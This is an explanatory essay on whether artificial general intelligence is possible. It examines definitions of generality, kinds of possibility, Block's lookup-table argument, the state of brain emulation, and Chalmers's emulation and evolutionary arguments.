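# Whether artificial general intelligence is possible, and whether humans could control it

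## Artificial general intelligence and the kinds of possibility

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do every task a human can, at least as well as a human. A narrow AI system can do only the job it was built for, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. AI systems already do a wide range of human tasks, and several large companies say they aim to build AGI.

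Philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have asked whether AGI is possible and whether people could control it. Control means being able to direct, correct and stop it, even when it would otherwise act differently. The question of control would be moot if AGI were proved impossible, but a good case that AGI is possible makes control a practical concern.

The debate over whether machines can be intelligent is as old as the field of AI. In 1955 four researchers, including the mathematicians John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, proposed a summer project at Dartmouth College on the premise that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2022) defends a more cautious version of that conjecture, that nobody knows of a logical or mathematical reason why AI must fail.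 Rapaport adds that this does not guarantee success in our lifetime, or even before the heat death of the universe. Much of the argument about AGI concerns whether something with no known barrier in principle will be achieved in practice.

### What "any human task" leaves open

The claim that machines could do "any" human task could mean that each task could have its own machine, such as one for chess and another for translation, or that one machine could do them all. A collection of narrow systems would satisfy the first, weaker reading, but nobody would call it a general intelligence. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, takes the stronger reading, which requires a single system that does most or all of the narrow tasks "in a coordinated fashion". Coordination matters because most jobs combine different tasks. A doctor reads a scan, weighs it against what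 the patient has just said, and explains the result to someone who is frightened. A general intelligence would also need to learn, because people pick up trades that did not exist when they were born, and a machine with a fixed set of skills, however large, could not do that.

Then there is the question of which human. No human can do every task a human can do. Against the average adult the bar is low for skilled work, since the average adult cannot remove an appendix. Against the best specialist in every field it is higher than any person has ever reached, because the machine would have to match all the specialists at once. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates the levels with three labels:

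- AI, in Chalmers's special use of the term, is a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers defines these levels to argue that each will lead to the next. They all depend on a single scale of intelligence on which any system can be placed. Chalmers assumes such a scale for simplicity and admits that others might reject it. A machine that proves theorems better than any mathematician but folds laundry worse than a child has no obvious place on that scale. A definition based on tasks avoids this problem because it only requires a comparison on each task.

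AGI can be measured against an average adult or a specialist. Either is an equally good example of what is possible when asking whether a machine could match people at a given task, because both exist. The choice matters a great deal for predicting when somebody will build AGI, since two forecasters who expect exactly the same progress can give very different dates if they use different standards.

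The definition must also specify whether physical work counts. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Chalmers quotes, wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This covers only mental work. Nursing, plumbing and picking fruit are human tasks too, but a machine without a body can't do them. Good counted designing machines among the intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could presumably design the body it lacked, though somebody or something would still have to build it.

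The list of tasks an AGI must be able to do should leave out those whose wording excludes machines, such as running a marathon as a human being or composing a song with no machine involved. If such tasks counted, AGI would be impossible only because of how they were worded.

Under this definition, what counts is what the machine does, whether or not it is conscious. Chalmers makes the same stipulation, reasoning that a system with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world either way. But the machine must do more than make a good impression. The philosopher Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it asked what else came to mind when they thought of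 their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can be gullible, and Block points out that they can also reject an intelligent machine for its machine-like style. Both errors are less likely when the task has a result that anyone can check, such as whether a bridge stays up.

### Generality relative to tasks and a budget

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that gaps like these are a defect in the concept itself. In Majumdar's view, the sentence "this system is AGI" is undefined, and so neither true nor false, until four things are specified: a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives each task its weight, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B that limits computing power, memory, number of attempts, time and the use of outside tools. AGI then becomes a relation, AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), which holds when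 an agent A meets nine conditions. The simplest condition, breadth, requires the agent to reach a set score with a probability of at least 1 − δ on a task drawn at random according to μ, where δ is the tolerated rate of failure. Other conditions require that practice on some tasks improves performance on new ones, and that the agent's stated confidence matches its actual rate of success.

A system's average score depends on how much weight each task gets. Suppose a system scores 0.9 on translation and 0.2 on plumbing, and these are the only two tasks. If translation makes up nine tenths of the work, the average score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If the weights are swapped, the average falls to 0.27, though the system has not changed. Majumdar's central theorem rests on the same idea. The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the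 two scores. The agent then passes if all the weight is on the first task and fails if it is all on the second.

The reasoning is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Majumdar draws, because it applies only to agents that score below the threshold on some task. Another theorem in the same paper shows that an agent's lowest possible average, across all weightings of a finite set of tasks, equals its score on its worst task. So if that score meets the threshold, the agent's average does too under every weighting. Requiring an agent to do "any task a human can do" sets a threshold for its worst task. Majumdar accepts that such requirements are well defined but rejects them because anyone can lower the minimum score by adding one maliciously chosen task to the set. That objection is fair when the set is open-ended. The set of human tasks has vague boundaries, but nobody can add to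 it at will, because some human has to be able to do each task.

Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the weights can destroy an agent's generality, but the theorem behind this claim holds only for changes larger than the tolerance δ. Arbitrarily small changes would be enough only if the agent were already at the edge of failure. If an agent may fail on 5 percent of tasks and now fails on none of the tasks it meets, more than 5 percent of the weight would have to shift onto tasks it can't do before it failed the breadth condition.

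The demand to name the tasks still holds despite these objections. If "any task" meant literally any task, it would include problems that no program can solve, such as determining, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running. AGI would then be impossible for a reason that has little to do with matching people. Learning is limited in a similar way. All learning methods do equally well when averaged over every conceivable pattern in the data, so a method can be good only at the kinds of pattern that actually occur. Humans have limits too, and Majumdar notes how badly they do at large-scale arithmetic. "General" therefore has to mean general over the range of things humans do.

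The requirement that a machine work within a budget of time and money also still applies, and it matters more, because most tasks have deadlines and costs. A machine that needs ten thousand years to write a good legal brief cannot do a lawyer's job.

None of this makes AGI contradictory. "Tall" is also a relative word, since a tall child is shorter than a short basketball player, yet tall people exist. Majumdar's paper gives good reason to ask anyone who announces AGI which tasks the claim covers, how performance was measured, and what resources it took, but no reason to think that the announcement could never be true.

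### Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Arguments about what machines can do need a concept of a machine that does not depend on current hardware. The mathematician Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. A Turing machine is a simple abstract computer with a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's current state and the symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. With suitable rules, it can add numbers, sort names or play chess, though very slowly. A universal Turing machine reads the rules of any other Turing machine off its own tape and carries them out, much as one laptop can run many different programs. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can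 work out anything a person can work out by following a mechanical procedure. "Mechanical" has a technical meaning here. One requirement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) explains, is that the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions. Church and the logician Kurt Gödel had their own mathematical accounts of computation, and both turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

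The Church-Turing thesis concerns procedures that someone could follow by rote, and it doesn't establish whether human thinking is such a procedure. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* quotes an encyclopedia entry on AI that infers from the thesis that stored-program computers "can reproduce mental processes". The philosopher Jack Copeland calls that inference the Church-Turing fallacy. The thesis also doesn't establish which tasks are practical, because a Turing machine has unlimited tape and time. A task it can do may still be far beyond any computer that anyone could build.

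### Logical, physical and practical possibility

The word "cannot" can express several kinds of impossibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples. No one can be a married bachelor, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature. One cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because no available plane is fast enough. One cannot castle in chess while the king is in check, because the rules forbid it. Fred cannot be the killer if the evidence in a murder case rules him out. The same sentence can also be true in one sense and false in another. In the entry's example, Caesar could have left the palace, because the doors were unlocked, but in another sense he could not have left, because he had promised to meet Cleopatra there.

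Three senses of "possible" matter most for questions about machines. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, and practically possible if people could bring it about with knowledge, time, energy and money they have or could get.

In *The Epistemology of Modality*, Mallozzi, Vaidya and Wallner (2007) picture the kinds of possibility as nested regions, with the practically possible inside the physically possible and the physically possible inside the logically possible. Whatever people can bring about must obey the laws of nature, and whatever obeys the laws of nature is free of contradiction. The reverse is not true in either case. Many philosophers add metaphysical possibility between the logical and the physical. Water without hydrogen, for example, involves no contradiction in the words alone, but the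 nature of water seems to exclude it. Metaphysical possibility matters a great deal in debates about consciousness, but the other three kinds are enough for AGI, which concerns only what a machine does.

What is practically possible can change. Airline passengers today can't get from London to New York in under an hour, but a richer or more determined society might make that possible. The words "could get" in the definition are therefore flexible, and two people who disagree about whether AGI is practically possible may only be assuming different budgets or different centuries. The laws of nature and logic do not change, even when people's opinions about them do.

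People may be able to build something and never do it, so showing that artificial general intelligence is practically possible does not show that it will be built. Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that would keep intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, including disasters, disinclination and active prevention.

"Possible" can also describe only what people know, and this sense is easily confused with the others. Someone who says "it's possible that the train has left" means that they don't know whether it has. "Impossible" has the same ambiguity. In a review of a book that argues that AGI cannot exist, Rapaport distinguishes an "Epistemic Cannot" (no currently known method will work) from a "Logical Cannot" (there can be no such method), and objects that the book's evidence for the second supports only the first. Physicists before Newton and Leibniz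 had no calculus, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the problems it solves had no solution.

### Testing the distinctions on cases

| Case | Logically possible | Physically possible | Practically possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A round square | No | No | No |
| Travel faster than light | Yes | No | No |
| A table with a reply to every possible conversation | Yes | No | No |
| A brain simulation that needs a million years for each second | Yes | Yes, if a computer can simulate a brain at all | No |
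| A computer that plays chess better than any human | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A round square is impossible by definition. Every point on a circle lies at the same distance from the centre, while the corners of a square lie farther out than the middles of its sides. We can know this without an experiment, and no discovery could overturn it. Novelists, however, can describe faster-than-light travel without contradicting themselves. It is ruled out by a law of nature that physicists found by studying the world, so it might be possible if they have the law wrong.

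If a computer can imitate a brain at all, the slow brain simulation breaks no known law, but it is too slow to be useful. A simulation that had started at the Big Bang, about 13.8 billion years ago, would by now have covered less than four hours of a person's life. It might qualify as AGI under a definition that sets no limits on time or other resources. If tasks have deadlines, it fails nearly all of them, including answering a question within the asker's lifetime. An argument that concludes "a computer could simulate it in principle" may show only that a simulation this slow is possible.

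A machine could in principle play chess perfectly by writing out every possible move and every reply to the end of every game, but Rapaport points out that the complete tree of games would take more space and time than the universe contains. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable, meaning that it has a solution in principle but the time or memory needed to find it grows too fast with the size of the problem. Computers still play chess superbly because they use heuristics, which are methods for finding a good enough answer rather than the perfect one. Since AGI has to do tasks only as well as a human, an argument that perfect performance is out of reach does not count against it.

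Philosophers have built a famous argument on the table of conversations. In the test that Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block recast the test as a definition that does not depend on a judge, in which conversational intelligence is the disposition to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of messages, "whatever they may be". Block then described a machine that meets this definition without thinking. Its programmers list every message that could open a conversation and write one sensible reply to each. They then list every message that could follow each of those replies, write one sensible reply to each, and continue until they have covered an hour of talk. The machine only looks up the replies. Block concluded that it has no intelligence at all, although its conversation is faultless.

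With 30 symbols, enough for the letters, a space and a little punctuation, a message of 10 characters can take 30¹⁰ forms, or about 590 trillion. A message of 100 characters, roughly one sentence, can take 30¹⁰⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁴⁸. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry of the table, there would be too few atoms to cover every opening message of 55 characters, and the table would also have to cover the rest of the conversation.

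The programmers would still have far too many replies to write if they skipped gibberish, which makes up nearly all of those messages, though Block's definition requires replies to gibberish too. Suppose that at each point only two characters, on average, could sensibly come next. There are then 2¹⁰⁰ messages of 100 characters, or about 10³⁰. The count passes the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 266 characters, so leaving out gibberish lets the programmers cover only a few more sentences of a conversation that is supposed to last an hour.

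*In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (Shieber, 2015) reports a more careful calculation, based on the physical limits on how much information a region of space and time can hold and transmit. Under these limits, a machine that had only memorised its answers could pass a Turing test lasting at most a few seconds. A machine that keeps up a sensible conversation for an hour must therefore be doing something other than looking up stored replies.

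Block's and Shieber's claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of possibility. Block's claim is about what the word "intelligence" means, so his machine only has to be logically possible, because a definition fails if it gives the wrong answer in any coherent case, however outlandish. Shieber's claim is about machines that could exist in this universe, which makes it more useful to anyone who wants to know what is going on inside an actual computer. The calculation shows that physics rules out one way of holding a conversation, but other ways are physically possible, since people hold conversations with brains that weigh about a kilogram and a half.

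### What follows from what

**What exists is possible.** Logicians take it as an axiom that whatever is necessary is true. It follows that whatever is true is possible, because if a true statement were impossible, its denial would be necessary and therefore also true, which is a contradiction. So one working example refutes any proof that a thing is logically or physically impossible. Existence alone doesn't establish practical possibility, which concerns what people can bring about. The Sun exists, but nobody can build one. Something people have made, such as the chess computer, is possible in all three senses. Something only nature has made, such as the human brain, is logically and physically possible, but its existence doesn't settle whether people could build one.

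Being able to imagine something does not prove that it is free of contradiction. Someone who has not tried dividing 1,001 can imagine that it is prime, but it equals 7 × 11 × 13, so the idea is contradictory. Similarly, a program that determines, for every other program, whether it will ever stop is easy to describe and sounds useful, but it cannot exist.

Philosophers disagree about whether being able to imagine something shows that it is possible. As Mallozzi and colleagues recount, Stephen Yablo compares conceiving with seeing, because it gives evidence that further facts can overturn. Chalmers holds that a certain kind of conceiving guarantees possibility, but only if no further reflection could undermine the reasoning behind it, and it is doubtful that any human meets that standard. Peter van Inwagen also compares conceiving with sight, but he is more sceptical. Eyes are reliable for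 nearby things and poor at great distances, and he thinks judgements about possibility are similarly limited. People can be trusted on everyday questions, such as whether the couch would fit against the other wall, but should withhold judgement on exotic cases.

Whether imagining AGI shows that it is possible depends largely on how detailed the imagined scene is. Films about talking robots picture AGI from the outside and leave out how it works, which is where a contradiction might lie if there is one. Failing to imagine AGI proves just as little about whether it is impossible. If someone cannot picture how a machine would write a good novel, that shows only the limits of that person's imagination.

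**"Logically possible" is the weakest claim of possibility, and "logically impossible" is the strongest claim of impossibility.** Anything practically possible is also physically possible, and anything physically possible is also logically possible. A logically possible thing, such as a starship that outruns light or the table of every conversation, may still violate every law of physics. If something is logically impossible, no new physics, invention or amount of money could make it possible. "Practically possible" is the strongest claim of possibility because it implies the other two kinds, while "practically impossible" may mean only that the thing costs too much this decade.

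Each kind of impossibility claim needs different support. A claim that something is logically impossible needs a proof, and Rapaport describes the usual method, which is to assume that the thing exists and derive a contradiction. Turing's successors use this method to prove that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible because it conflicts with well-tested laws of physics, so the case against it is as strong as the evidence for those laws. The evidence for practical impossibility is usually a list of failed attempts or an estimate of cost, and either can go out of date.

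The same ordering applies to control. A proof that a controllable AGI is a contradiction in terms would settle the question, but showing that it involves no contradiction would offer little reassurance, since a perpetual motion machine is also logically possible but physically impossible.

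## The argument from the brain and from evolution

The human brain is a physical object, so it is physically possible for an object to do everything that people do by thinking. In 2010, Chalmers set out two arguments that people could build a machine that does the same. One is that people could copy the brain. The other is that evolution produced the brain without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something as good. He used both to support a prediction that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist within centuries.

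### The emulation argument

Chalmers's argument from copying the brain has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.

It follows that there will be AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulating a brain from simulating it. A simulation matches the original's outputs by whatever means, while an emulation matches them by reproducing the original's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which could write convincing new entries but, if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, would probably make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would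 either recall the memory or report that it had none.

Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and nothing in biology suggests that the brain is an exception. Someone who disagrees has to hold, as Descartes did, that something nonphysical moves the brain's matter. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness affects behaviour, he sees little reason to think that a machine could not reproduce its effects, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

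A machine in this sense doesn't have to be a computer. Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that even if he is right, engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same processes.

Two arguments support the claim that people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that physical processes at the smallest scale can be simulated to any desired accuracy, so a simulation of all the brain's smallest parts would emulate the brain. This argument concerns only physical possibility, since such a simulation could be far too slow to be useful. The second is that science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and has not hit an obvious limit. This suggests that emulation may be possible in practice, but it is an extrapolation.

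Several critics attacked this premise in a symposium on Chalmers's paper. According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen held that the brain is inseparable from its immediate environment. In his reply the same year, Chalmers answered Heylighen that people could simulate the environment as well, or give the AI a robotic body, though this would take more computing. Plotnitsky had also suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate soon. Chalmers replied that he expected good simulations of individual cells and their connections by 2100. He allowed another century for whatever else inside neurons matters to intelligence, and one more for the body and its surroundings. He called these estimates seat-of-the-pants.

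The premise that an emulation would be AI is almost true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour and an emulation reproduces the brain's behaviour at least approximately. John Searle objects that an emulation might still understand nothing, but this objection is not about its behaviour.

However, one emulated person would fall short of AGI. To match specialists in every field, people would have to emulate many specialists and get them to work together, or give one emulation a very long education. Chalmers concedes that, past a certain level of accuracy, a better copy of a brain is not more intelligent. So the emulation argument alone supports the possibility of human-level AI, but superintelligence requires a further argument.

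Even without the timetable, if the brain is a machine, then a machine that does human tasks is logically possible, because brains already do them. Anyone who offers a proof that AGI is logically impossible then has to explain how brains differ from anything people could make, and why the proof doesn't also apply to brains.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a more formal version of the idea that computers can simulate physics. According to his proposal, now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. This goes well beyond the Church-Turing thesis, which covers only procedures that a person could follow by rote, because it also applies to physical systems that don't follow a procedure, such as thunderstorms.

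An ordinary Turing machine can't satisfy the principle for quantum systems in Deutsch's strict sense, so he described a universal quantum computer that could. Ordinary computers also face a practical limit, because describing the quantum state of n particles, each with two basic states, generally takes 2ⁿ numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer doesn't have to write out these numbers because its own parts are in quantum states too.

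Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, set out the argument that people build on the principle:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws determine how it changes over time. In quantum mechanics, a system cut off from its surroundings changes according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ). Here H, the Hamiltonian, describes the energies and interactions of the system's parts, t is time and ħ is a constant of nature. Applying U(t) to the starting state gives the state at time t.
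3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal quantum computer can simulate this change to any precision.

According to this argument, a computer could in principle simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith, who hold that AGI is "mathematically impossible" because people are too complex to model, reject the argument for three reasons.

Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. They are right, and this is their only objection that bears on possibility in principle. But it leaves the conclusion unproved without refuting it. To show that no computer can simulate a brain, someone would have to find a process in the brain that affects behaviour and that no computer can reproduce, and Landgrebe and Smith offer none. They describe themselves as strict materialists and say they do not claim that the dynamics of a complex system are uncomputable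 once known. The emulation argument also needs only a good approximation of a brain, which is much less than the perfect simulation of every finite physical system that Deutsch's principle asserts.

Their next objection is that nobody could obtain the inputs. Someone would have to specify H and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the environment, with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This objection is mainly practical, because it concerns what people can find out. But quantum theory also rules out measuring the complete unknown state of a single object, so it is physically impossible to make an exact copy of a particular living brain by measuring it.

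AGI doesn't require a copy of a particular person's brain, though. People can learn to cook even though no two of their brains are in the same state, so a vast number of starting states would work. People who work on emulation also work mostly with neurons and synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, rather than trying to track particles. A human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or one for every trillion of Landgrebe and Smith's particles.

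Whether that coarser description is enough is an open question. Landgrebe and Smith point out that intoxication disrupts thinking. Alcohol does this without rewiring the brain, so the model has to include some chemistry. That doesn't mean it has to include every particle, since the brain constantly replaces its molecules and people still think clearly.

Landgrebe and Smith's remaining objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one course of events and would not predict an open environment. This is true, but human brains don't solve the problem of forecasting the world either, and AGI only has to do as well as they do. Landgrebe and Smith themselves use "intelligence" to mean the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. An exact simulation with cameras and a robotic body would do this as well as the original brain. The objection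 applies only to a simulated brain sealed off from the world.

Landgrebe and Smith grant that the brain could be simulable in principle. Their thesis is that people cannot obtain the necessary models in practice, so their case for calling AGI "impossible" has to rest on their wider argument about complexity. On the brain argument, they and their opponents disagree about what people can measure and build.

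### How far brain emulation has come

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. In September 2026, Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported in *CerebroSim* a simulation with that many of each, run on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. However, a simulation can have as many neurons and synapses as a brain without having the brain's wiring.

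A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every connection between them. The table compares the largest maps, as listed by Zanichelli and colleagues, with some of the largest simulations. Feng and colleagues describe the mouse and human simulations, and the fly figure comes from *FPGAFly* (2026), which fits a fly's connectome onto a single reprogrammable chip.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest wiring map | Simulation |
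|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete | Models with a simulated body that reproduce basic behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Complete | 166,700 neurons, including the nerve cord |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre with 120,000 neurons, 0.2% of the brain | 9 million neurons of the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre with 16,000 cells, 0.00007% of the brain | 86 billion simplified neurons |

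The fly simulation uses a real wiring map, but no such map exists for the human brain. Feng and colleagues start from magnetic resonance scans, which show the brain's regions and the bundles of fibres between them but not individual neurons, and their program fills in the connections. To save memory, it regenerates synapses by calculation as needed instead of storing them all. The resulting network has the size and rough layout of a human brain but not any particular person's memories or skills.

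A German team has done something similar on the JUPITER supercomputer, with a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, which matches the human cortex in size. The mathematical physicist Thomas Nowotny, quoted by Tangermann in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, says researchers can make simulations the size of a brain but "can't make simulations of the brain".

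Brain mapping is quickly getting cheaper. Researchers who mapped the roundworm in the 1970s and 1980s traced its neurons by hand on printed photographs with coloured markers, as the biologist Gerry Rubin recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. AI did nearly all of the reconstruction for the map of the male fly, which has more than 300 million connections. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost at about $16,500 per neuron for the worm and $100 for recent work on zebrafish larvae. A human connectome would cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron and $86 billion at $1, which *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects for about 2030. Even the lower figure is more than anyone has offered.

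Estimates for the mouse have fallen even faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and cost $200–300 million for imaging, plus $7–21 billion for people to correct the tracing. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, says he now thinks it would take about five years and $100 million. He credits a technique that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that checks the tracing. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a mouse brain.

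Even a perfect wiring map would leave out a lot, because electron microscopes show where synapses are but reveal little about the molecules that determine how strong they are or how easily a neuron fires. Researchers can fill in some of this by recording neurons in a living animal, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical constraints to keep whole-brain recording in mammals extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

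They plan to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to larger brains that people can map but can't fully record. The plan can work only if such rules exist and also hold in larger brains.

Models of the fly brain give some reason for optimism. One uses 127,400 neurons, over 50 million connections and very simple rules for when a neuron fires, and *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) accepts it as a genuine whole-brain model despite those simplifications. Models of this kind have correctly predicted which circuits the fly uses for feeding and grooming, so a crude model can capture at least some behaviour. Models of the worm are less encouraging. Although the worm has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986, forty years later the models still reproduce only basic behaviours.

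Computing power used to look like the main obstacle. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) used 2008 estimates of the operations per second needed to simulate one neuron: about 1,000 for a very simple model, 1.2 million for an electrically realistic one, and 1,000 to 10,000 times that for models that divide each neuron into many compartments. Simulating the brain's 86 billion neurons would therefore take roughly 10¹⁴, 10¹⁷, or 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, depending on the model. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 managed 10¹⁶. LineShine has a peak of about 2.7 × 10¹⁸, which is enough in theory for the electrically realistic model but not for the most detailed one.

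Those old figures cover only arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues now identify memory and the speed of moving data between chips as the main hardware limits on emulating mammal brains. Emulating a mouse brain requires one to two terabytes of memory, several times what the largest single graphics chip holds. But according to the summary of their report, the main barrier to better emulations is experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

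Forecasts vary with what people count as success. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and expects one based on a primate connectome in about ten. Schons finds it plausible that a human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. In November 2026 Stanford announced a plan to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about the plan's feasibility and usefulness. A model trained this way could match the brain's recorded activity without copying what causes it, which would make it a simulation in the sense of the diary example.

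No evidence reviewed here suggests that emulating a human brain is physically impossible, but no one has shown that it can be done in practice, and researchers have not yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

### The evolutionary argument

Engineers might not need to copy the brain at all. Chalmers's other argument is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and nonmiraculously.
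2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.

The words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" exclude supernatural help and extraordinary luck. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to flight, because birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The argument allows for an AI that works nothing like a brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

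The brain's existence is already evidence that intelligence is physically possible, and evolution adds little to it. Evolution does give a hint about how hard intelligence is to make, because it produced intelligence without planning or aiming to. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the inference from evolution's success to what human engineers could do can be understood in two ways.

The argument from evolution can mean that if blind evolution solved the problem, it can't be extremely hard for clever people. That requires separate evidence about how clever the people are. Anyone confident enough in engineers to accept the conclusion hardly needs the argument from evolution, because they could expect such engineers to solve problems that evolution couldn't.

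The argument from evolution can also mean that people could rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power that would take. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive, and at a generous 100,000 neurons each, they have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Allowing for other animals raises the total to 10²⁵. With the simplest neuron model, at 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, compressing a billion years of evolution into one year of computing takes 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though the crudest models they mention would give about 10³⁴ by the same multiplication. In 2012 they judged that even a century of progress in chips at the usual rate would not provide enough computing power. Fourteen years later, the fastest machines are only about 100 times faster.

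Engineers could skip much of this work. Much of evolution went into things like immune systems, it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal, and it often selected against intelligence because big brains need a lot of energy. Shulman and Bostrom say they can't tell whether skipping this work would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten. The calculation rules out a brute-force rerun of evolution, but with that much uncertainty it is little help in judging whether a more efficient one is feasible.

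### Whether human intelligence was a rare success

The fact that evolution produced humans may be no evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to consider the question. Their inhabitants would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

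Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a fair coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who exist. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in the first ten rooms, whereas if it landed tails, the chance was 1 in 100. The probability of heads is therefore 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 percent. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more observers. Tails has a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred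 times as likely as heads. This exactly cancels the evidence from your room number, so the probability of heads is one half.

Self-sampling gives the sceptical result for evolution. All evolved observers find that intelligence evolved, whether that was easy or hard, so the observation favours neither. Self-indication favours easy evolution by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because up to that many times more planets would have observers like us if intelligence evolves easily. This rescues the argument, but anyone who accepts self-indication and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many such observers has to become certain that we live in one. Self-indication also settles a biological question with almost no biological evidence, which ought to make people suspicious of it.

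Animals that are not human ancestors provide better evidence, because observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own line but could find nothing like it in others. On Earth, something like it evolved in both octopuses and crows. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and the use of tools. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. One named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

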